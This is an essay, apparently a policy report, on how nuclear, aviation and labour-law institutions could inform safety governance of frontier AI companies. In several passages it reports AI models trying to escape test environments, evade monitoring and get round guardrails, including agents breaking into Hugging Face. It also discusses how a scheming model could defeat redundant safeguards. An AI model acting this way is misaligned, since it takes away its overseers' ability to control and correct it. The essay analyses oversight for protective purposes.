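American reactors have become much safer by most of the industry's measures. In 1980 the typical plant had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns for every 7,000 hours of operation, or roughly one every six weeks. The figure was below two by around 1990 and well under one by the end of the 1990s. The workforce's combined radiation dose at the average reactor fell by more than four-fifths between 1980 and 2000. Plants also produced more electricity, generating 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980, 66% in 1990 and 88% in 2000.

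It is much harder to say how much of this INPO caused. Every utility joined, so there are no non-member plants to compare, and several other things changed in the same period. After Three Mile Island, the NRC ordered expensive changes to equipment, control rooms and emergency plans, and stationed inspectors at the plants. From the late 1990s, many states opened their electricity markets to competition. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram (2012) found that deregulation and the mergers that came with it raised reactors' output by about 10%, mostly by shortening outages. Deregulation therefore explains some of the later rise in output, but it can't explain the fall in emergency shutdowns, because most of that fall came in the 1980s.

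Camacho cites a 1998 MIT study that concluded INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. The study modelled INPO's effects, so its result depends on the model's assumptions. INPO's executives make a similar case to their members in financial terms. One told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how INPO and the NRC worked together. INPO had privately criticised the plant's management for years, with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC learned that operators had been sleeping in the control room and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO then told the owner, Philadelphia Electric, that its recovery plans were inadequate and that senior management was at fault. The company's chairman and president left in 1988, and the plant restarted the next year. Peer pressure removed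 two executives, something a regulator rarely attempts, but only after the NRC had closed the plant and the company was losing money every day.

Rees reaches much the same conclusion. He calls INPO's method communitarian regulation, in which members of an industry enforce shared standards on one another. He thinks it worked only because utilities knew that if they ignored INPO, the NRC could do something worse. Rees relied heavily on interviews with insiders, who had reason to speak well of INPO, so their admission that they needed the NRC is more convincing.

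Both bodies can also miss problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold back the pressure. The NRC's own review found that the agency, the plant's owner and the wider industry had failed to follow up earlier warnings about such leaks.

The chair of the NRC, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". He has also cited the industry's strong safety culture to justify fewer NRC inspections. If Rees is right, that reasoning is mistaken, because INPO's authority over a reluctant member comes partly from the inspectors whose work Nieh wants to reduce.

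### New reactor companies hold back

Dozens of new companies, many of them founded by technology entrepreneurs, now want to build reactors in the United States. In April 2026 Camacho found that several were reluctant to join INPO. Natura Resources was the only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors that had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Oklo, backed by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, said it hoped to join as early as that year. Aalo Atomics said it was "too early" to commit fully before it knew how the NRC would oversee small commercial reactors. Others did not reply or did not say.

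Timing explains some of this. Most of these companies have designs but no plant to visit, and INPO developed around large conventional reactors. INPO says most of the leading new firms have joined, signed confidentiality agreements with it or begun early talks. Insurers may eventually push the rest to join.

But Scott Morris, a former NRC official, told Camacho that new companies are trying to make money and will question anything that doesn't contribute directly to profit. They have never benefited from fewer shutdowns, so they see INPO as more red tape. The older utilities, by contrast, had seen one company's accident threaten them all. If nuclear startups with the same investors as AI companies, and based in the same city, are reluctant to join a body with a 46-year record, AI companies probably won't copy it unprompted.

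### Reporting mistakes without fear

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport flew into a Virginia mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what their clearance allowed and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots about the mistake, but TWA's pilots never heard about it.

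The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded in 1975 with a scheme for reporting such near misses, but pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could take away their licences. So in April 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports under the new Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS).

A pilot, controller, mechanic or cabin attendant who makes or sees a mistake can report it to NASA. Analysts read the report and may phone her for details. They remove everything that could identify her and send back the slip with her name on it as proof that she filed. If the FAA learns of the mistake from another source, it will not fine her or suspend her licence, provided she filed within ten days and broke the rule unintentionally. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. NASA sends alerts about urgent hazards and publishes the anonymous reports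 in a database that anyone can search.

People have filed around two million reports, which is good evidence that they trust the system but weaker evidence that it prevents crashes. NASA itself warns against using the reports to work out how common a problem is, since people choose what to report and a rise may only mean that more of them are filing reports. No one can separate the effect of ASRS on accidents from that of other changes. The Dulles crash also led the FAA to require ground-proximity alarms in airliners, and those alone must have saved many crews from flying into hillsides.

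Asianet Newsable reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models tried to get round guardrails, escape from test environments or evade monitoring. A neutral body could collect reports of such incidents from every company and warn the others, which nobody did for TWA. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a survey of the field, notes that scholars have begun to study nuclear and aviation reporting systems for this purpose.

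The incentive to report would be harder to copy. ASRS gets candid reports partly because the FAA can promise to waive a penalty it would otherwise impose. AI researchers hold no licence, so a regulator has no such penalty to waive. They are more likely to fear their employers, and NASA's promise would not have protected pilots from their airlines either. A reporting system for AI would need either legal protection against dismissal or a licensing system that gave the regulator a penalty to waive.

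### Training crews to speak up

In December 1978, a United Airlines flight circled near Portland, Oregon, while the captain worked on a landing gear problem. His crew mentioned that fuel was getting low, but too gently for him to realize how little was left. The engines stopped and the plane crashed, killing ten people. American accident investigators told airlines to teach captains to listen and junior crew to be assertive. NASA held a workshop on the subject in 1979, and United started a course in 1981.

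The training became known as crew resource management, or CRM. Captains learn to brief the crew and ask for objections. Junior officers learn to state a concern, propose an action, and repeat the concern more forcefully if the captain ignores them. Crews then practise on a whole simulated flight and watch a recording of it. The FAA made such training compulsory for airline crews in the 1990s.

Researchers have evaluated CRM far more thoroughly than most attempts to change workplace culture. *Team Training in the Skies* (Eduardo Salas and colleagues, 2001) reviewed 58 evaluations. Trainees generally liked the courses and their attitudes improved, and most studies that looked at behaviour found that they worked together better in the simulator or cockpit. Paul O'Connor and colleagues (2008) pooled 16 evaluations and found large effects on attitudes and behaviour and a smaller one on knowledge.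 Neither review could show that CRM reduced accidents, because accidents are too rare for a study of one airline to detect a difference.

Robert Helmreich, a psychologist who helped develop the training, and his colleagues reported two further problems in 1999. Improved attitudes faded over time, even with refresher courses, and a small number of pilots came out of the course more hostile to its ideas than before. Still, the evidence that ordinary employees can learn to challenge a superior is better in aviation than almost anywhere else.

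AI companies could use the same drills. A company could rehearse its response to an escaped agent with the people who would be on shift, and find out whether a junior engineer will stop an expensive training run without asking a manager. The two and a half hours at OpenAI suggest that such rehearsals are needed. But unless employees can also stop a run without being penalized, training may do less in an AI company than in an airline, because a captain who ignores a fuel warning could die with everyone else on the plane, while a manager who ignores a worrying test result is usually in no such danger.

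### What AI companies have so far

*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) examines aviation and nuclear power for lessons that AI companies could use. Working from regulatory documents, expert assessments, incident statistics and case histories, the three Oxford researchers drew four lessons from each industry and made five recommendations to AI industry consortia and two to national regulators. They argue that voluntary initiatives can improve safety by using the companies' own expertise and money, without burdening them too much. The history of INPO supports this only where a regulator backs the initiative, and no American regulator has the power to shut down an AI laboratory as the NRC shut down Peach Bottom.

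One of the consortia they had in mind was the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. The companies promised a charter, a working group and an executive board in its founding statement, *Our purpose*. The Forum now has workstreams on biological, cyber and nuclear risks, on security, and on the companies' own safety frameworks. It also runs a fund for safety research, and its members have agreed to share information about threats. None of this involves sending one company's engineers into another for two weeks, and the Forum does not rate its members.

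A stronger body may follow. On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a Frontier AI Standards Body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. The industry funds FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises it. Three days later Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.

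| | INPO | Frontier Model Forum | Hassabis's proposed body |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it checks | How each plant runs, day to day | Nothing by inspection | Models, for up to thirty days before release |
| Membership | Voluntary, but insurers expect it | Voluntary | Voluntary at first, later a condition of deployment in the US |
| Who stands behind it | The NRC, which can close a plant | Nobody | A federal supervisor, if it follows FINRA |

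Hassabis's body would test models for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Testing just before release would have missed both incidents Robinson describes, because they happened inside OpenAI during testing and training. Nguyen and colleagues want companies to give evaluators access to internal systems too, under multi-year agreements that tie access to funding so that a company can't quietly withdraw either. They also propose certifying a company's processes and monitoring, which is closer to what INPO does, because a certificate for one model goes out of date as soon as the model changes.

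Nguyen and colleagues have doubts about who should pay for safety evaluation. Banks used to pay the agencies that rated their mortgage bonds, and those ratings proved worthless in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA tries to limit such conflicts of interest by giving public members a majority on its board, though they may acquire conflicts of their own over time. Nguyen and colleagues would let companies pay for shared testing equipment but keep all industry money away from the people who define what "safe" means. They also want evaluation to become a profession, with stable careers and rules against using it as a stepping stone to a job at the companies.

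FINRA also examines and registers individual brokers and can bar them from the industry, powers that the AI proposal leaves out. An AI body with these powers would come close to licensing AI researchers.

### Whether AI companies are hostages of each other

Reactor owners have a strong reason to care about each other's mistakes. After Three Mile Island, the NRC kept other Babcock & Wilcox reactors shut until their owners had made changes. The law also makes owners share the cost of an accident. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) explains that the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps liability for an accident at the insurance available to the industry. Since 1975, much of that insurance has come from the other owners. If damages exceed the first layer of insurance, owners owe a share for every reactor they have, now about $160 million each. A company with twenty reactors could therefore owe some $3.2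 billion for an accident at another company's plant.

AI companies don't have to pay for each other's accidents, and they compete for the same customers. In 1979, nuclear utilities mostly had regional monopolies, so they could teach each other how to run reactors without losing customers. An AI company that showed its rivals how it trains and monitors a model might lose its lead. If one company has a scandal, its customers may well move to another.

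AI companies may be more exposed to one another politically than commercially. After the incidents of 2026, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia said that if AI experiments had become unsafe "we have to shut the labs down", and he meant all of them. Tom's Hardware reports that the White House called in the heads of the largest companies together, and that six of them promised to police themselves. Fear of collective punishment persuaded the nuclear utilities to found INPO. The chemical industry had the same fear after Bhopal, but its self-regulation programme, Responsible Care, has a much poorer reputation.

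A government could also create the shared loss by law, by requiring frontier companies to buy insurance from a common pool and to pay more into it after any member's accident. Each company would then want to know how careful the others were, and the pool's insurers would need somebody to inspect the companies. *Catastrophic Liability* calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel to frontier AI for this kind of scheme. Premiums would be hard to set, because nobody has decades of data on AI accidents.

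### Hazards that nobody can measure yet

Nuclear engineers know what they are trying to prevent, and can calculate how hot a core will get without cooling water and count the pumps that would have to fail first. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) points out that AI capabilities change so fast that what a pre-release audit needs to check keeps changing, and that people disagree more about what to measure in AI than about airworthiness standards. An inspector can confirm that an AI company's staff follow their procedures and still not know whether those procedures would contain the next model.

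This weakens the case for ratings more than the case for the other measures. Nobody needs a theory of machine intelligence to check that an automatic shutdown works, that two people must approve a change to the safeguards, or that the night shift knows whom to call. Globes' *בכיר נוסף עוזב את OpenAI ומזהיר* notes that Anthropic, too, has admitted to accidentally disabling some of its safeguards through wrong settings. Other industries have known for decades how to catch such errors.

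Redundant safeguards may protect less well if the system itself is working against its overseers. Suppose a model has to get past three safeguards, each of which fails once in a hundred attempts. If they fail independently, all three will fail together once in a million attempts, which is why redundancy works so well against worn valves and tired mechanics. But a model that looks for weaknesses may find one trick that defeats all three, so that the second and third add almost nothing. It can also try many times. Anthropic found that its Opus 5.5 model attempted to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs, according to Asianet Newsable. If ordinary use were like those tests, a company that ran the model a hundred times would have a 78% chance of at least one attempt.

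Mowshowitz agrees with Robinson that OpenAI's culture is broken and would welcome the practices Robinson wants, but thinks they are what the industry needed six months ago. He thinks a culture good at preventing ordinary accidents would not be enough for systems more intelligent than the people supervising them.

Nuclear plants do have some experience with intelligent opponents. They vet their staff, plan for sabotage by insiders and hold mock attacks to test their guards. AI companies could borrow these practices too, and they would help against models of roughly human ability. But they depend on defenders being able to imagine what the attacker will try.

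Robinson largely accepts this. He told NPR that a model may become better at getting out of its container than people are at keeping it in, and that safety will then depend on whether it wants to do the right thing. He has also said of alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, that "we don't know how". His second demand follows from that, and it would require far more of the companies than hiring a few reactor engineers. Regulators don't let a utility run a reactor that it can't show to be safe. If AI companies had to meet the same test before building significantly more capable models, they would have to stop until the science existed. OpenAI did not promise to do that in its reply to Robinson.

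## The case for organising researchers inside the companies

No American regulator can shut down an AI laboratory, but its staff might be able to. Few researchers know how to train a frontier model, and a company that lost many of them at once would have to slow down. Some of these researchers therefore want staff to agree on what they will refuse to do, and to back one another when an employer asks them to do it. Staff would then enforce a safety norm themselves, without waiting for a licensing board or an inspectorate.

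### Alexander's argument

The writer Scott Alexander argued in November 2026 that leading AI researchers have bargaining power because they are scarce. A coffee chain can replace striking baristas, so the baristas need legal protection at every step. If a dozen leading AI researchers threatened to walk out, Alexander thinks their employer would want to negotiate whatever the law said. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that pay packages for the most sought-after researchers have reached hundreds of millions of dollars. A commentary for Brookings, the Washington think tank, calls the loss of staff potentially fatal for an AI laboratory, and notes that OpenAI's employees brought back their dismissed boss, Sam Altman, by threatening to leave. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed that threat in November 2023, and Altman returned within five days.

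Alexander then notes that American labour law protects "concerted activity", which roughly means two or more employees acting together over their conditions of work. They don't need to win a union election or even use the word "union". Once they have formed a group, the company cannot legally fire them for belonging to it or for planning demands together.

This protection covers working conditions, so Alexander argues that many safety demands are also workplace demands. Researchers have a stake in how many people work on the safety team, whether outsiders audit their work and what happens to colleagues who report a danger. They also have a stake in whether AI systems that can do AI research are built, because such systems would take their jobs. He expects this last issue to attract colleagues who have never worried about AI safety.

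His boldest suggestion is that staff groups at rival companies could make matching promises. Suppose OpenAI told its researchers to build a new kind of model whose reasoning would be harder to monitor, and said that Anthropic would build one first if they refused. The researchers could ask their counterparts at Anthropic whether they would strike if Anthropic tried to build one. If both groups promised to strike, neither company would need to fear that the other would get ahead. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes something similar, a pledge that binds nobody until enough researchers have signed. Either arrangement would make refusing safer for the researcher in the earlier worked example.

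Alexander concedes that Meta or the Chinese company DeepSeek could still build the model, and that companies may replace strikers. He also concedes that the danger of AI destroying the world probably doesn't count as a working condition, because it would harm everyone else just as much. Promises between staff at two companies might be legally questionable, he admits, especially if the chief executives had quietly encouraged them. He would still welcome such promises, because AI might reach human level before the courts rule.

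### What the law protects

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 supports his basic claim. Section 7 gives most private-sector employees the right to act together for "mutual aid or protection", with or without a union. In *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962), seven machinists walked out of a bitterly cold workshop in Baltimore after the furnace broke down. They had no union and had made no formal demand, but the Supreme Court held that the company could not fire them.

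However, the Act does not cover supervisors, meaning people who use their own judgement to hire, discipline or direct others. The courts also exclude managers who make company policy. A senior researcher who only guides a project may still be covered, but a research director probably isn't, so the people who are hardest for a company to replace may have the least legal protection.

The Act would also give little help in Alexander's example. The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces it, has long held that employees lose the Act's protection if they refuse one part of their job while being paid for the rest. Researchers who refused to work on the new model but continued their other projects would risk losing that protection. Walking out completely would be safer, but under a 1938 Supreme Court ruling, a company can permanently replace people who strike over pay or conditions. It can't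 quite fire them, as Alexander puts it, because they keep a right to return when a suitable job opens up.

Speaking in public carries a different risk. In 1953 the Supreme Court let a television station fire technicians who had handed out leaflets attacking its programmes. The technicians were in a dispute with the station, but the leaflets didn't mention it. Researchers who call their employer's model dangerous without connecting the danger to their own working conditions could lose protection in the same way.

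If a company breaks the law, the usual remedy is reinstatement and back pay, minus whatever the employee has earned elsewhere. The company would owe very little to a researcher whom a competitor hired the following week. The law therefore does little to deter companies from firing the researchers Alexander has in mind, though he says himself that their scarcity is their main protection.

Matching promises raise the hardest legal question. Antitrust law generally exempts workers who combine to pursue their own interests as workers, but they lose the exemption if they combine with employers to restrain trade. The Supreme Court ruled in 1945 that a New York electricians' union had done this when it joined local manufacturers and contractors in shutting out competitors. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), a New York Times report carried by the Irish Times, says AI companies fear antitrust trouble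 if they agree among themselves to pause. Staff could make such an agreement more safely than their bosses could, provided it really was their own idea and concerned their own work.

### What researchers have done so far

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of several AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The statement warns that AI may soon automate AI research and improve faster than people can understand or control. It asks the US government to back an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Metz and Ghaffary's *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* reported that more than 1,100 people from nearly a dozen firms had signed by that afternoon. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington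 to slow AI down* soon put the count above 1,290.

Signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. Anthropic said it supported the petition (*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). OpenAI said the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future" (Allwork.Space, 2026). Google said only that it was committed to developing AI safely. When the list had 1,134 names, about three-quarters came from Anthropic and OpenAI, and only 62 from Meta. A pact between staff groups would need much more support at Google and Meta.

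The statement asks governments to build tools that somebody might use later. It doesn't ask any employer to slow down, and nobody who signed it promised to refuse anything. Bosses signed it too, so an employee's signature is little evidence that they would defy their boss. The statement's value lies more in what John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, called "common knowledge". A researcher who privately worries about the pace of AI can now see that more than a thousand colleagues and rivals do too. People need to know that others share their belief before it can become a norm.

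The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff targets employers more directly. The Irish Times describes it as a project to create stronger safeguards and help workers "hold a company to its safety commitments". Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced it in September 2026 and asked people who stayed in their jobs to think about how to use their leverage. Alexander says the coalition already supports employees interested in organising. A public list of demands or an agreement with a company would be better evidence of its strength.

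Small groups of elite researchers have had more visible effects. Curi reports that OpenAI researchers and other employees say they helped move the company from resisting regulation towards backing a transparency bill in Illinois and an independent auditing bill in California. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Lovely (2026) credits the staff for this reversal in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, which draws on internal Slack messages.

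Employees have a motive to claim these victories, and Curi's sources also say that executives were adapting to a political backlash. OpenAI says it bases its policy positions on what it sees in its own technology. These cases also all concern donations and legislation. Getting an executive to cancel a donation is much easier than getting a company to cancel a training run, because the company could lose its lead. OpenAI also accepts only limited dissent. On 1 October it dismissed three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. A later section examines these dismissals.

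### Leaving or staying

Other researchers have given up on changing their companies from inside. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, publicly resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. Chivers (2026), in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*, reports his charge that the rush to build self-improving AI was a gamble with everyone's lives. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", whereas Anthropic's understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first". If he is right about Anthropic, its staff hold cautious beliefs but have no norm that would make anyone act on them.

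Public attention to AI risk surged in the days after Coxon resigned, according to *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Researchers still employed at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind voiced similar fears under their own names, and four days later Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace. Coxon's resignation was not the only cause, because the Hugging Face attack had already alarmed many of these people. But one Anthropic employee wrote that Coxon had taken "the group chat public", which suggests that colleagues had been waiting for somebody to go first.

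In October the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind today's models, urged others to follow. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio 2026), he argues that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with the main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He rejects the argument that each company must win because its rivals would be worse. He says he played down the risks of his own research for years because he wanted to continue it, and he suspects that others are doing the same. But he grants that there are reasons to stay, above all that insiders have better information and more resources. Bengio has a stake in this, since he wants recruits for LawZero, the non-profit laboratory he founded in Montreal.

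The usual terms for this choice come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who dislike what an organisation is doing can leave, which he called exit, or complain and try to change it, which he called voice. Voice carries more weight when the organisation believes people might leave. But the first to go are often those who care most about quality and would have complained hardest, so easy exit can make an organisation worse. Hirschman's examples included parents who move their children from a declining state school to a private one.

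Much of the case for staying rests on who would replace the researchers who leave. A reply to the appeal *Do you work at an AI lab?* argues that a replacement would probably be almost as good at making models more capable and would care far less about the danger. Researchers who cared about the danger seem to have made a difference at OpenAI. William Saunders, who worked there for three years, recalls that an early draft of its Preparedness Framework left open whether the company would release models at the "Critical" risk level, the most severe. He and several colleagues objected, and OpenAI promised not to release such models unless it could first reduce the risk. Saunders later resigned, and wrote that many or all of those who had spoken up had since left too.

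A hypothetical example shows how such departures can weaken a norm. Ten researchers learn that their manager wants to skip a safety test. All ten think this is wrong, but they differ in how many colleagues must object before they will. One will object alone, another after one colleague has objected, a third after two have, and so on up to the last, who waits for all nine others.

| What happens to the one who would object alone | How many of the other nine object |
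|---|---|
| She stays and objects | 9 |
| She has already left quietly | 0 |
| She has left but condemns the plan publicly, and the others count her as an objector | 9 |
| She has left quietly, but a staff group makes each of the others willing to object with one fewer colleague | 9 |

In the second row, nine people still think the manager is wrong, but none of them objects. Most real teams probably have several people who would be willing to object first, so a single departure rarely has this much effect. But Bengio addresses his appeal to everyone who puts safety first, and if it worked, they would tend to leave together.

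A company could repair the damage by hiring another researcher who is willing to go first. If it doesn't, a lot depends on whether people leave quietly. Saunders had planned to. At the time, OpenAI required departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it or risk losing shares they had already earned, a practice it has since moved to undo. Even a public departure may work only once, because someone who has left won't hear about the next skipped test. Joe Benton found a partial answer when he left Anthropic's safety team for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI companies' systems. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) says that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety. By moving to METR he gives up his say inside Anthropic, but his job will be to look for problems at several companies.

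Staying at a company to object from within can also fail. Hirschman described officials in Lyndon Johnson's government who privately opposed the Vietnam War but did not resign. Their colleagues treated each of them as the resident doubter, which made their objections predictable and easy to ignore. Some AI researchers plan to stay so they can raise the alarm in an emergency. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* doubts that this will work for most of them, because companies will probably share the most alarming information only with senior staff, and an insider gets only one chance and needs clear evidence to use it.

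The two cases for staying also rest on opposite assumptions. A researcher who says her work does little harm because someone else would do it assumes that the company can replace her, while Alexander assumes that it can't. Both can be right if a company can replace one researcher but not fifty at once. If so, an organised threat to leave should achieve more than fifty separate resignations or fifty separate complaints. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, wants staff to object loudly inside the companies and some of them to resign in public. He thinks companies give way partly because they fear their staff will come to see them as "the bad guys".

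### What organised researchers would want

Organised staff may not agree about safety. *Pacing the Frontier* attracted so many names partly because it asked for so little. One signatory from OpenAI compared the race to a runaway nuclear chain reaction, while one from Anthropic stressed that a US-led effort would protect the free world. They might well disagree about whether to pause while China continued. A staff group would have to decide in advance which orders its members would refuse, and it would probably lose members as that list became more precise.

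The group might also end up defending its members' pay. KQED's *Tech Workers Have Long Resisted Unions* (2026) notes that Silicon Valley's office workers have largely stayed out of organised labour. However, *The Future of Tech Labor* (Sum, Konvicka and colleagues, 2025) describes mass layoffs and surveillance that now give tech workers ordinary reasons to organise. Alexander's legal strategy also encourages a focus on members' own interests, since the Act protects researchers best when they talk about their own jobs. If they organised against the automation of AI research, a company might buy them off with generous severance pay and automate the work anyway.

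The revolt at OpenAI in 2023 should worry anyone who expects researchers to use their power for safety. The staff used that power against a board whose legal duty was to put the company's mission before profit. They may sincerely have thought that the board had behaved badly, but many of them also stood to make a great deal of money from a share sale that Altman's dismissal had put in doubt. Demanding a slowdown would instead require them to put their principles before their financial interests, which would be particularly hard now that OpenAI and Anthropic are both preparing to sell shares to the public. Researchers on work visas would also risk their right to stay in the country.

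One source close to the administration complained to Curi that these researchers had "neutered" OpenAI as a leader on policy. If they organised, a few hundred unelected and very well-paid people would be deciding how fast a technology that affects everyone should develop. A few executives decide this now, so organised staff would at least add a check, but they would have no more claim than the executives to speak for the public.

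Finally, researchers have leverage only while companies need them. Alexander thinks self-improving AI could start to make them obsolete as early as 2027, so he wants them to organise quickly. If he is right, they will be weakest when the systems they worry about become most dangerous. Promises they win now may not outlast their bargaining power. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, but dropped the promise in 2025. Researchers who expect to lose their leverage would do better to use it to secure safeguards that don't depend on it, such as a law, or outside evaluators with a contractual right to see what the company is doing.

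## The case that codes and pledges fail without outside enforcement

Sceptics doubt that researchers or their employers will keep their promises once doing so requires sacrifices. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, noted that at least 84 initiatives had already published ethical principles for AI. He worried that companies' declarations gave politicians a reason not to regulate. If so, an unenforced code may be worse than no code. Sceptics therefore want someone outside the company to have the power to punish breaches.

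### Mittelstadt's comparison with medicine

Many of the 84 sets of principles resemble those of medical ethics, which tell doctors to respect patients' choices, do good, avoid harm and treat people fairly. This similarity encouraged people who hoped AI ethics would work as medical ethics had. Mittelstadt argued that principles influence doctors only because medicine has four other things that AI development lacks.

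Medicine has a common aim that AI development lacks. Doctors disagree about treatment, but they share the goal of making the patient better, and the law gives them a fiduciary duty to put the patient's interests first. The company that pays for an AI system, the people who use it and the people it affects may all want different things, and the company's main duties are to its shareholders. This is still largely true, although Anthropic and OpenAI are now public benefit corporations. Their directors must weigh a stated public purpose against profit, but generally only shareholders can sue them for failing to do so.

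Medicine also has a long professional history, including disasters that changed its rules. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on prisoners, and the Belmont Report of the 1970s followed the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. In 2019 Mittelstadt could find no comparable turning point in AI. The agent escapes of 2026 may become one, since more than a thousand researchers signed a public statement within days of learning about the attack on Hugging Face. But the medical scandals mattered because people turned them into specific duties, such as obtaining a research subject's consent. AI researchers do not yet have a common rule, across companies, for what an engineer must do when an agent escapes.

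His third point, that AI lacks proven ways to turn principles into practice, has weakened the most. In 2019 the typical principle was that AI should be "fair" or respect "human dignity". People mean different things by these words, so two teams could make the same promise and build incompatible systems. Frontier companies now test their models for particular dangerous abilities and publish frameworks that say which safeguards each result requires, which gives engineers much more concrete guidance. However, Mittelstadt asked for methods proven in real companies, and OpenAI already had such a framework when its agents broke into Hugging Face.

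The last difference is accountability. Legislators have made companies more accountable since 2019. The European Union's AI Act, for example, allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover for developers of general-purpose models. But individual researchers still have no professional licence that could be revoked.

Mittelstadt suggested licensing the developers of high-risk systems, perhaps starting with those who build facial recognition for the police. But he also warned against treating AI's problems as the failings of unethical individuals, since "developers will always be constrained by the institutions that employ them". This is a serious objection to relying on researchers' norms alone. It also applies to licensing, unless the licence gives researchers the power to refuse an order.

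### What codes and oaths change

Jennifer Kish-Gephart, David Harrison and Linda Treviño pooled more than thirty years of research in *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels* (2010) to compare how the person, the issue and the organisation influence unethical decisions at work. They analysed having a code of conduct separately from enforcing it. Merely having a code made no detectable difference, but people made fewer unethical choices in organisations that enforced theirs.

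Later work has qualified both results. *Good apples in good barrels* cautions that the finding on enforcement comes from a limited number of studies. *The Deterrent Effects of Ethics Codes for Corporate Crime*, a University of Maryland dissertation that also pooled earlier research, concluded that codes do some good on their own, and that enforcement and support from top managers also help. The two reviews disagree about whether a code alone helps slightly or not at all, but both find that enforcement helps. Kaptein (2009), in *From Symbolic to Substantive Documents*, adds that a code's effect depends on its content, how often and how well the company communicates it, and whether senior and local managers make it part of the work.

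In most of this research, the employer enforces the code, so the reviews support the claim that codes need penalties but don't show that the penalties have to come from outside. A company has good reason to dismiss a buyer who takes bribes, because the bribes cost it money, but much less reason to discipline a manager who skipped a safety test to meet the chief executive's launch date.

Only one experiment has directly tested the effect of a computing code of ethics. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half saw a short version of the ACM code, with a link to the full text, and read that it was the backbone of the company's culture. The others read only that the company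 had strong ethical standards. Everyone then faced eleven decisions, such as whether to collect more data about users, and for each one chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the eleven decisions, among students or professionals. One situation resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company's diesel cars ran software that cut their emissions only during official tests. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code were willing to write test-evading software, as were 21 of the 56 who had not seen it.

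The experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect. With this many professionals, the researchers had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the code shifted answers by at least about 27 percentage points. The participants also had nothing to gain or lose from their answers. Kish-Gephart and colleagues found that several influences were better predictors of what people did than of what they said they would do, so a questionnaire may miss part of a code's effect. Even so, the test reasonably resembles what happens when a new employee opens the company handbook.

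Nineteen students in the study by McNamara and colleagues recognised the Volkswagen story, and none of them would have written the software. The researchers suggest that developers may make better choices when they can connect a decision to a scandal they have heard of. But the students who followed the news may already have cared more about ethics. Emerson Murphy-Hill told NC State (2018) that the question now was what the profession could do to promote ethical behaviour if its code had no effect.

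### The Dutch bankers' oath

An oath is more demanding than a code, because each person has to make the promise aloud. Since 2015, Dutch law has required everyone who works in a bank to swear to put customers' interests first, among other duties. If a banker breaks the accompanying code, a disciplinary body can impose a fine of up to €25,000 and ban her from the industry for up to three years.

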